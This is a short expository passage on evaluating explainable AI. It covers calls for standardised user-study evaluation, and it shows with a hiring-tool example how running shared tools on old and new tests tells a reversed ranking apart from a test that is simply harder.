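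*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments with users, proposes a compromise. It finds that many researchers design their own evaluation methods, which makes results hard to reuse. It calls for a standard evaluation system divided by task, type of user and goal. The system would have to add new methods and improve or drop old ones. The 2025 seminar that Stumpf and colleagues organised worked towards a similar aim through reusable experiment designs.

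When the field revises its aims and adopts a new test, scores on that test can't be compared with scores on the old one. Researchers can reduce this problem by running some of the same tools on both. Suppose a hiring tool helps applicants spot eight of ten unfair rejections on the old test but only five of ten on a harder replacement. If a rival tool drops from seven to six, the ranking has reversed, and researchers would need to find out why before discarding the old results. If every tool drops by about three, the new test is probably just harder, and the earlier comparisons still hold.
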